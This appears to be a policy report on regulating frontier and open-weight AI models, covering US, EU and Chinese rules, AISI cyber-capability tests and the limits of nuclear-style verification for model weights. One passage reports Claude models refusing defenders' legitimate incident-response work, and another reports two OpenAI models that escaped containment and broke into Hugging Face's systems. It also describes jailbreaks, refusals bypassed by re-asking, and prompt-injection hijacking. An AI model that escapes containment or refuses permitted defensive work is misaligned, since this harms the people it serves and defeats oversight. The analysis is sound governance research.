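Suppose an American company has trained a closed model using 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The model can break into well-defended company networks, and the company plans to sell access to it worldwide, with filters meant to block attacks. Ten days before the launch, a tester finds a prompt that reliably gets past the filters.

Under the American framework, the outcome depends on the company. If it volunteered the model, the NSA has probably designated it as covered, and officials may have found the same prompt during their 30 days. They can urge the company to wait, but the framework does not let them require it. Commerce could send another export letter, which would raise the same legal doubts as the first.

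If the SAFE AI Act were fully in force as drafted, government evaluators would have started testing the model before the company's staff used it. The commerce secretary could block the launch until the company repaired the filters. But in the first 18 months after enactment, the secretary would have only the emergency power, and the company could argue that a model nobody outside the company can use is not yet an immediate danger.

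Under EU law, the company would have notified the Commission long before, because it knew its training budget. It could still launch on schedule without permission. But launching with a known and reliable jailbreak would probably break its duty to reduce systemic risks, so it could face a fine. The Commission could also later request that it restrict the model in Europe. If the fine worried the company enough, it would probably launch in the United States and delay the launch in Europe.

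Small changes to the example produce larger differences.

| Change to the example | US framework | SAFE AI Act draft, fully in force | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company does not volunteer | No review | Testing is compulsory | Duties apply anyway |
| The danger is biological, and the model is poor at hacking | Outside the cyber benchmark | Testing, if the federal standards cover biology | Duties apply as before |
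| A small distilled model has the same skills after 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Covered if it scores above the threshold | Depends on how the law defines a frontier model | No presumption, but the Commission can designate it |
| Only the company's staff will use the model | No release to partners, so no 30-day review before it | Testing before internal use | Largely outside the Act until the model reaches the market |
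| The company will publish the weights | Reportedly excluded | The secretary could block publication, if it counts as deployment | Duties apply, but withdrawal cannot recall copies |

Distilled models are the one case where the American framework is better designed than EU law. Its threshold is based on what a model can do, so a company cannot avoid it by using little compute to train a model on a stronger model's answers. In the EU, somebody would first have to notice the small model and persuade the Commission to designate it.

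The Commission's power to withdraw a model is of little use once the weights are published, so it would have to raise its concerns between the developer's notification and the release. The Act sets no fixed period for this. A rule requiring developers of open-weight models with systemic risk to wait 30 days between submitting their safety report and releasing the model would give the Commission that time without delaying hosted models.

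## Chinese open-weight models and the proposals to restrict them

A government that wants to stop a dangerous open-weight release has to influence the developer before publication, and most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models. US officials considered discouraging or barring American businesses from using Chinese models, and dozens of technology companies signed a letter defending open weights.

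### The dispute over Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that within a day of the model's release on July 16, it had displaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding (writing the parts of a website that users see). *China* (2026), a risk briefing by the consultancy AKE, reports that independent evaluators placed it third among model families on several broader, composite benchmarks, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

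By July 20, US officials were weighing a response. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes a mixture of regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and security warnings, which could discourage companies from using Chinese models without an outright ban. Officials also considered sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Moonshot became an obvious candidate for sanctions in September, when US agencies accused it of distilling Fable 5.

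The industry letter appeared on July 24 with 77 organisations as signatories, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. The chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft were among those who signed. The signatories argued that open systems make advanced AI cheaper to adapt and more widely available. They also asked officials not to confuse distillation, which every major lab uses, with unlawful copying. For copying, the letter recommended "targeted legal and commercial frameworks", as quoted in CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*.

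OpenAI and Google signed within days. This was a quick change of position for OpenAI, which Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had grouped with Anthropic on July 22 as a lab urging caution. Trump's adviser David Sacks and others warned that such caution could lead to regulatory capture, meaning safety rules that mainly protect the largest companies. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that Anthropic became the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Both sides had a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

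Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 in a post on the company's site. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought a ban on business use would address neither danger that worried him. The first is that an authoritarian government builds the most powerful models and uses them for military superiority or repression, which it could do without publishing them. The second is that someone uses a powerful model for a cyber or biological attack, which a legitimate American business is unlikely to do.

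Amodei also supported stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The letter's signatories held that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a vaccine campaign takes years.

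Amodei's testing proposal could come closer to a ban than the post suggests. A meaningful test of an open model has to measure what the model can do after modification, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did. A hosted model with dangerous abilities could pass because its provider's filters block their use, while an open model with the same abilities would fail. In June, Amodei had also called for a power to block models. Combined with that power, compulsory testing would not affect most open models, but it could prevent the open release of frontier models, the part of the market where Anthropic makes its money. Amodei responds that tests should decide the matter and that new training methods may make open models safer.

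### How far open models trail in cyber ability

The adaptation buffer lasts only as long as closed models stay ahead of open ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured that lead in its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested two Chinese open models, found the closed models that had performed about as well, and counted the months between the releases.

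| Open model | Test | Closed model used for comparison | Gap in release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | Separate cyber tasks | Matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | Simulated network | Matched Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate cyber tasks | Matched Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 months, so the true lag is longer |

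AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models, but on the simulated network DeepSeek's model did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the cyber frontier.

The separate tasks tested skills such as finding flaws, reverse-engineering programs and breaking into websites. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks. Only eight were at expert level, so the test provides the least evidence about the most dangerous work. The attack on the simulated network required 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs per model, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to sustain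 a long plan.

AISI regarded the network result as weaker evidence because it had few such networks and nobody was defending them. Its researchers also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they probably understated those models' abilities slightly. Other estimates of the lag are similar. In June, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, put it at five to seven months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier given four to eight months for AI ability in general, a figure taken from outside data.

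Claude Mythos Preview was announced on April 7, 2026. If a lag of four to seven months held, an open model would have matched it between early August and early November. AISI cautioned against such projections because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large jumps, and open developers might not make similar ones on schedule. The measurements also exclude Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had promised for the end of July. But at the end of that period, maintainers of open-source software had not patched most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

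Open models were also cheaper to run. At list prices, one full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. Extra runs help when a model succeeds only some of the time, but not when it can never complete a necessary step.

### What tests of their safeguards show

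The open models' safeguards barely slowed AISI's testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused tasks that involved reverse-engineering programs, and the testers asked again. CAISI, which has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, has found the same weakness. CNAS (2026) describes one report in which a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, such as hijacking webcams and running romance frauds, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

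These results matter less for open weights than they would for a hosted service, because a skilled attacker would remove the refusals anyway. Weak refusals mostly help people who lack that skill.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) cites tests in which Chinese models were far easier to hijack, and says several of them write less secure code depending on who the user is. A hijacked model follows instructions that an outsider has hidden in material it is processing, such as an email. The risk to companies that let such a model act on their behalf is a good reason for security warnings and purchasing rules. It is a weak reason to stop publication, because a company can avoid the risk by choosing another model.

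### What a ban would cost

Defenders of openness got one of their best examples in July, when the two OpenAI models that had escaped containment broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, Hugging Face's staff first asked Claude Opus and Fable to help investigate. The models refused much of the work because their guardrails treated analysing an attack like carrying one out. The staff then got useful information from a version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed to run faster. The lack of safeguards that counted against Chinese models in CAISI's tests was an advantage here. Vetted-access programmes are meant to let defenders use closed models for such work, but a team responding to an intrusion may have no time to apply, and it still depends on the provider's permission.

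AISI lists stability among the benefits of open models, along with privacy, adaptation and research. An organisation can build on an open model for years because no provider can change or retire it.

Openness also limits the power of a few suppliers. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88% of US businesses' API use. Its author works for Reflection, an AI developer with an interest in the argument, but that level of concentration would worry most competition regulators. Any company with suitable computers can offer an open model, and competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Start-ups have built products that depend on those prices. Harry Godfrey, whose association represents nearly 200 of them, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies",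 according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

For foreign governments and companies, the strongest attraction is independence from the US government. The June export order showed that it could cut off their access to a hosted American model within hours. The day after the order, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 with a permissive licence and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government followed a day later with a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese lab Sakana promoted its own as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". An article in Lawfare presents all three as responses to the order. The developers must have trained the models before the order, but they clearly believed that customers now feared American controls.

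Users who avoid American suppliers can become dependent on Chinese ones. Another Lawfare article compares open weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese firms once sold to countries such as Ethiopia. The weights cost almost nothing, but using them requires chips, data centres and services, which are far more expensive. The comparison fits those purchases better than the weights themselves, because a downloaded model keeps running whatever its developer or the Chinese government later decides. Users depend on China mainly for the next version, and that dependence grows as the old version falls behind.

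### What each proposal could reach

A ban on business use could protect law-abiding companies from hijacking and insecure code, and Chinese developers would lose American customers. The ban would not remove copies that criminals already have. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, notes that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. A company can run a model on its own machines, fine-tune it and rename it, and an inspector would need access to the weights to identify it.

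The Entity List, which officials considered using for several Chinese labs in 2025, is a poor tool for such a ban. It names foreign organisations to which Americans may not send controlled goods, software or technology without a licence, so it does not stop Americans from downloading a file that a listed organisation has published. Listing Moonshot would make American firms wary of working with it, but would not by itself make Kimi K3 illegal to use. The Commerce Department has a more direct power to prohibit transactions in foreign information technology, including its use, and applied this power to the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024.

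A ban on hosting would affect the largest models most. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, so a user needs about 20 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each to load it. Most American companies would therefore use K3 through a cloud service, and the government could order those services to stop offering it. But attackers could rent chips abroad, or rent machines from a provider that doesn't examine what its customers run. The ban also wouldn't stop people from running small models, because these fit on a single computer.

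By mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower American response of purchasing bans, support for domestic open models and technical defences against distillation. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which distillers had done to draw out the model's reasoning.

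Export controls can restrict what a developer needs to build a model, before it has anything to publish. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For Chinese developers, these are mainly advanced chips, the machines that make them, rented computing power in other countries, and the outputs of American models. The controls appear to have some effect. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI founders think a shortage of computing power leaves their country about two years behind. AISI's much shorter gap is consistent with this if Chinese labs use distillation to make up for missing chips, as Amodei believes. The difference could also mean that the founders exaggerate or that computing power matters less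 than they think. In any case, these controls only slow development, whether the future model would be dangerous or merely good, and they don't affect files already online.

The tiered release proposed in *Beyond the Binary* would draw that distinction. An article in Just Security similarly favors matching the mode of release to each model's risk over trying to keep public information from particular countries. A low-risk model could go straight online, a riskier one could go to vetted users first, and the most dangerous would be available only as a hosted service. The tests used to choose a tier would have to cover modified versions of the model and its marginal risk. Z.AI voluntarily followed a similar sequence with GLM-5.3, so the approach is practical for an open developer.

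The weak point is jurisdiction, because American testers can examine a Chinese model before publication only if its developer or Beijing agrees. If they first see it at publication, they can still warn defenders and ask American hosts to wait, but the tiers no longer control who gets the weights. Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thought China might cooperate on biological weapons because it is also at risk from them.

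The Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, proposes using an antitrust exemption to get more American open models released. AI labs want the exemption so that they can share information about theft and distillation. In return, they would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations. The institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because they can't plan around American releases, which are occasional and voluntary.

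This would give businesses a better choice without forbidding anything. It would also put pressure on the evaluators, because a lab that wanted to keep its models closed would gain from failing the evaluation. If it kept the antitrust protection after failing, it would never have to publish. A fair version would let the lab substitute an older or weaker model that passes. Older models are a sensible place to start anyway, because they add the least risk beyond that of models already available.

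Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority. Public money could pay for measures that bring a company no revenue, such as filtering hazardous biology out of training data. But attackers choose the model that helps them most, and they could still use Kimi K3 if a safer American model existed. The safer model would benefit ordinary users, who would get fewer insecure answers, and researchers studying how to protect weights that anyone can modify. Chinese developers might also adopt the resulting protections if they cost little.

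### Whether weights are speech

American law treats a requirement to get official permission before publishing as a prior restraint, which courts rarely allow for speech. Requiring a license to release open weights therefore raises the question of whether weights are speech. The closest precedents concern encryption.

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Export rules required him to ask the State Department for permission to share it, and the department refused for both the source code and the academic paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and according to Lawfare, a federal district court held that both were speech and that the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint. A panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the court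 could decide, so *Bernstein v. United States* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests.

Two later appeals court decisions were more favourable to regulation. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the court agreed that encryption source code is protected speech, but said a less demanding standard applies when the government regulates what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another court upheld an order barring a magazine from posting a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs.

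Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, which was central to Bernstein's case. Nobody can read a trillion weights that way, and no person chose them to express an idea. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even so, they classify limits on open release as a prior restraint, a significant concession given that they set out to find legal ways to constrain dangerous AI. An article in Lawfare disagrees about the weights, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and have a claim to the strongest protection, though it acknowledges that the claim is contestable.

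The reason for a restriction may matter more than whether weights are classed as speech. A rule against models that can break into networks targets function, as the rule in *Corley* did, and could survive even if weights count as speech. A ban based on the political slant of a model's answers would be much harder to defend. CAISI's reports found both security flaws and deep ideological alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in the models, so a government that relied on both findings would weaken its case.

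American users also have rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it. In 2025 the Court upheld a law forcing the sale of TikTok, because the app could send Americans' data to China. That reasoning doesn't apply well to an open model, which can run on an American company's own computers without sending anything to its developer.

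Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. The Supreme Court set out the main protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must review the decision promptly, and the government must bear the burden of going to court and proving its case. Other cases require narrow, definite licensing criteria. The appeals panel in *Bernstein* objected that the encryption rules gave officials too much discretion, set no firm final deadline and allowed no judicial review.

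These protections suit open weights fairly well. The developer would keep the weights private during the review, so officials could still prevent an irreversible release. If officials missed the deadline, the developer could publish the weights. With a limit of, say, 30 days, the government would sometimes have to go before a judge with incomplete tests. That would be a real drawback for biological risks, which are slow to assess, but the deadline would also give officials a reason to start testing before the developer had finished the model.

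### Whether China is closing access itself

Beijing, unlike Washington, can stop a Chinese lab from publishing a model. According to CNAS (2026), Reuters reported in early July that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, with options that went as far as barring public release. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) links the talks to concern about the models' hacking abilities, a concern Washington had also cited in June.

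China's leaders have strong reasons to keep most models open. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which attract more users. Cheung and Wang add that open models give Chinese chipmakers models to design their chips for. The day after Kimi K3's release, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Cheung and Wang expect a compromise in which developers freely publish basic models, the government reviews frontier ones, and the most sensitive models stay inside China.

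Financial pressure could lead Chinese labs to withhold their weights before security policy does. By April some had begun to keep their newest weights private, and the newsletter ChinaTalk concluded that they could not afford to keep training expensive models and giving them away. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* expects a mixture of open and closed models. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have predicted a forced closure since January 2025, but open releases have continued.

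On October 16 the Chinese government published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. The banned group includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws.

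China's proposed export controls have exclusions similar to those in the US export rule of January 2025. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover access through APIs, websites and apps, or technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Exports of open-source technology would get simplified licensing. The American rule required no licence for publication, but the Chinese wording suggests that a developer might need one before first putting a controlled model's weights online. If the final text requires this, China will review those weights before publication, which the United States cannot make Chinese labs submit to.

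CNAS saw the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open weights, and its *A Closing Door on Open Weights* raises the question of what that would mean for AI sovereignty. Foreign users would keep the models they had already downloaded, but to use newer ones they might have to connect to servers run by a Chinese company, which could read their requests and cut them off. That would make misuse easier to trace but remove the independence that had made Chinese models attractive after the June order.

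The ministry took comments until November 15, and exporters had to register certain transfers in the meantime. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was available for download while the draft was pending. Its weights would therefore fall under the exclusion for public technology and stay in circulation under even the strictest final version.

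## How nuclear material is verified, and why weights cannot be counted the same way

If the United States and China agreed to keep the weights of certain models locked away, each would want verification, meaning outside checks on whether the other was complying. The usual template is the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which comes up more often than any other system in proposals for international AI governance, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

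The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field at over 1,300 sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) puts the agency's 2022 verification budget at about $150 million.

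### From declarations to measured stocks

Verification begins when a state declares its nuclear facilities, their layout, and how much material each one holds. Inspectors compare the floor plans with the buildings during and after construction to learn every route by which material could leave.

The IAEA divides facilities into "material balance areas", zones where the operator can measure whatever enters, leaves or stays (*Safeguards Glossary*, 2022). The operator of each facility keeps accounts by recording every batch and periodically measuring the whole stock.

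Inspectors check these accounts against the material. They count containers, weigh them, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory. Measuring everything precisely would take too long, so they take quick, rough measurements of many containers to detect whether a few have been emptied, and precise measurements of a random sample to detect whether a little has been taken from many. Baker reports that for the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a diversion, the removal of material from its declared use.

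Between visits, inspectors use seals and cameras to detect whether material has been moved. One type of seal has a fibre-optic loop and a battery-powered circuit that logs each opening. If the seal is intact and the cameras recorded no movement, the last measurement still holds. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge".

Inspectors also take environmental samples to find undeclared activities. They wipe surfaces with very clean cloths, and laboratories analyse single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The composition of a particle can show, for example, that a plant enriched uranium further than it reported. Such traces are hard to remove. Baker describes samples from three suspected sites in Iran, all of which contained processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain.

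If the agency cannot resolve a serious discrepancy, its board can refer the state to the UN Security Council. Governments then decide what happens next. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that in Iran's case, consequences took decades.

### How much can go missing unnoticed

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). The faster a state could turn the material into bomb parts, the sooner inspectors should detect a loss. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) lists the standard timeliness goals, which the agency may relax for states where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

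| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

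Critics think these quantities are too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, that a highly skilled designer could get a 1-kiloton explosion from 1 kg of plutonium and a 20-kiloton explosion from 3 kg.

To find losses, the operator and the inspectors use a simple formula, which gives the "material unaccounted for":

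material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

In a store of sealed items, such as complete fuel assemblies, the result should be zero, and anything else means a mistake or a loss. A plant that handles powders and liquids rarely gets zero, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to the equipment. The result can even be negative, as if the plant had gained material.

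Measurement errors matter most at reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel and extract the plutonium. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1% there. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is larger still. To limit false alarms to 5%, they would set the alarm at 1.645 times the uncertainty. A real loss must exceed that level by the same amount to be caught 95% of the time. It must therefore be at least 3.29 × 80 kg, or about 263 kg, which is almost 33 significant quantities. Lyman cites a similar calculation from 1990 by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which gave 246 kg for Japan's planned Rokkasho plant.

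More frequent measurement helps. If the plant closed its accounts monthly, it would handle about 667 kg between closings, and the same formula would give 22 kg. That is still nearly three significant quantities, and it excludes the error in measuring material inside the pipes. A thief could also spread the theft over many months, taking a little in each.

By 1994 a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan could not account for about 69 kg of plutonium. Much of it was probably stuck to the equipment, but measurements of this residue were uncertain by about 15%, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out that enough plutonium for a bomb was missing. The operator spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and more than two years passed before it reported a discrepancy below 10 kg.

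At Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant, a pipe leaked a solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. The plant's material accounts showed signs of the leak before any safety instrument did, but only eight months after it began. Lyman concludes that accountancy at such plants is far too slow, and these examples make that hard to dispute.

Even so, Baker found no known case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, the type the treaty requires. A diverter would have to get past seals, cameras and surprise visits as well as the accounts. States that wanted a bomb instead built secret facilities.

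### Secret sites in Iraq and North Korea

The worst failure of IAEA inspections was in Iraq, where inspectors missed a secret weapons programme in buildings next to facilities they visited. Their agreement with Iraq covered declared facilities and gave them little power to look elsewhere. The rest of the world learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after the country's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

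In response, the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, which states can choose to accept. A state that accepts it must also report activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making the centrifuges that enrich uranium. It must generally admit inspectors to the sites of these activities at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country. If the state cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the request at a nearby location. Inspectors still need to know where to look, and Baker considers tips from national intelligence agencies irreplaceable for this.

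Coverage remains incomplete. Of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements in 2024, 137 also had an Additional Protocol in force, and the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025).

Soon after North Korea accepted comprehensive safeguards, inspectors found that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites the case as evidence that several layers of checks make violations detectable. But governments failed to stop its nuclear programme, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has since carried out six known nuclear tests.

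The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept safeguards only at selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. An AI agreement that copied this arrangement would largely exempt the countries with the most advanced models. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent in this respect, because each side inspected the other's missiles.

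### The same steps applied to weights

An AI company could begin in the same way. Suppose it declares a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, and lists five copies in three data centres. These copies would be easier to measure than plutonium, because a program can calculate each file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes. Two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical, so inspectors would not have to allow for a 1% measurement error or for material stuck in pipes.

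Then an employee copies the one-terabyte file, which takes about 13 minutes over a connection that carries ten billion bits a second. The original stays where it was. The table compares this with the theft of 8 kg from a plutonium store, using invented figures and assuming perfect measurements.

| Entry in the accounts | Plutonium | Copies of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100 kg | 5 |
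| Receipts | 20 kg | 0 |
| Shipments | 30 kg | 0 |
| Closing stock after the theft | 82 kg | 5 |
| Unaccounted for | 8 kg | 0 |

The formula works for plutonium because whatever came in must have left, decayed or stayed. Model weights, however, can be copied without removing the original. The company's accounts are correct because all five declared copies are still there, but a sixth now exists elsewhere, and better measurement cannot reveal it.

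A company's inventory of model weights could include an entry for new copies. Nuclear accounts have a similar entry for plutonium created in a reactor, which inspectors can check by measuring how much heat the reactor gave off and estimating how much plutonium it could have made. Copying a file takes very little energy, so the only evidence might be a log on the company's own computers, which a cheating company could alter. Honest companies would also add new entries constantly, as they load the model onto more machines when demand rises.

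A one-month detection goal suits plutonium because a thief needs days or weeks to turn it into bomb parts, but it is also too slow for weights. A month is more than 3,000 times as long as copying the weights takes, and the thief can use them as soon as enough chips are available.

Seals and cameras would help only against someone who carries off a drive. Weights can also be sent over a network without breaking a seal, so inspectors would have to control the connection too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in a few data centres, with security that another country could trust to protect them even from insiders, though such security could take many years to achieve.

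A single lapse in monitoring weights would do permanent damage, because inspectors could later find every declared copy in place and still not know whether someone had made another. Nuclear inspectors have a better chance of recovering from a lapse. In September 2025, the United States' *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA's board said the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's highly enriched uranium. In an *Introductory Statement* to the board two months later, the director general of the IAEA (2025) urged Iran to give inspectors access to the stock. If inspectors regain access, they can weigh what is there and compare it with the last verified amount.

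Inspectors have no equivalent of environmental sampling for stored weights, because weights leave no residue where they were once kept. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) contrasts nuclear material, which border guards can detect by its radiation, with AI chips, which emit none. Weights are even harder to find than chips, because they fit on a drive the size of a paperback. The right to visit any building would be of limited use to inspectors who didn't know which drive to examine. Even if they had the right drive, they could not tell an encrypted copy from random data without the key.

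Of the methods used to verify nuclear material, human sources are the most transferable to model weights. An engineer who knows about a hidden copy can report it, whatever the accounts show. An agreement could protect and reward people who make such reports, although a government that tightly controls a small team could still keep a copy secret.

### Scarcity, thresholds and secrets

Plutonium and uranium are rare, and Baker describes obtaining weapon-usable material as the hardest step in making a bomb. Eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for perhaps one bomb, and each further bomb takes several more kilograms. The first copy of a model's weights is expensive to produce, but a group that steals one copy can make a thousand more for the price of the drives.

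No number of bytes marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of one shrinks a one-terabyte model to half a terabyte, often with little loss of ability. A small new model can outperform a much larger old one, and fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous after an inspection. Inspectors could use a capability threshold instead, but they would have to test the model. Unlike a measurement of plutonium's mass, the result would depend on how well the inspectors drew out the model's abilities.

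For uranium, at least, inspectors can also measure a physical difference between civilian and military material, because most power reactors use uranium enriched far below the level a bomb needs. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones. Civilian use of AI is also far more widespread than civilian use of nuclear material, since businesses and individuals run models on ordinary computers as well as in data centres.

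Inspecting a model's weights could leak them, because an inspector who can read the weights can also copy them, while measuring plutonium does not let an inspector take any. Nuclear inspectors also work near secrets, and states have found ways to limit what they see. A state can ask the IAEA to draw a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors measure only what goes in and comes out. Under New START, an arms treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. Baker takes such arrangements as evidence that states can manage worries about espionage.

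The equivalent for weights would be a device, trusted by both sides, that calculates the hash inside the company's building and gives the inspector only the result. This would confirm which file is there without revealing any weights, but it would not show what the model can do. To test that, inspectors would have to run the model, and with enough of its answers they could train their own copy by distillation. Limiting the number of questions would reduce this risk but make the test less thorough.

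### Proving that a copy is gone

The IAEA ends safeguards on nuclear material once it has been consumed, diluted beyond nuclear use or made practically irrecoverable. When a reactor splits plutonium atoms, it destroys them, so nobody can still have those atoms elsewhere.

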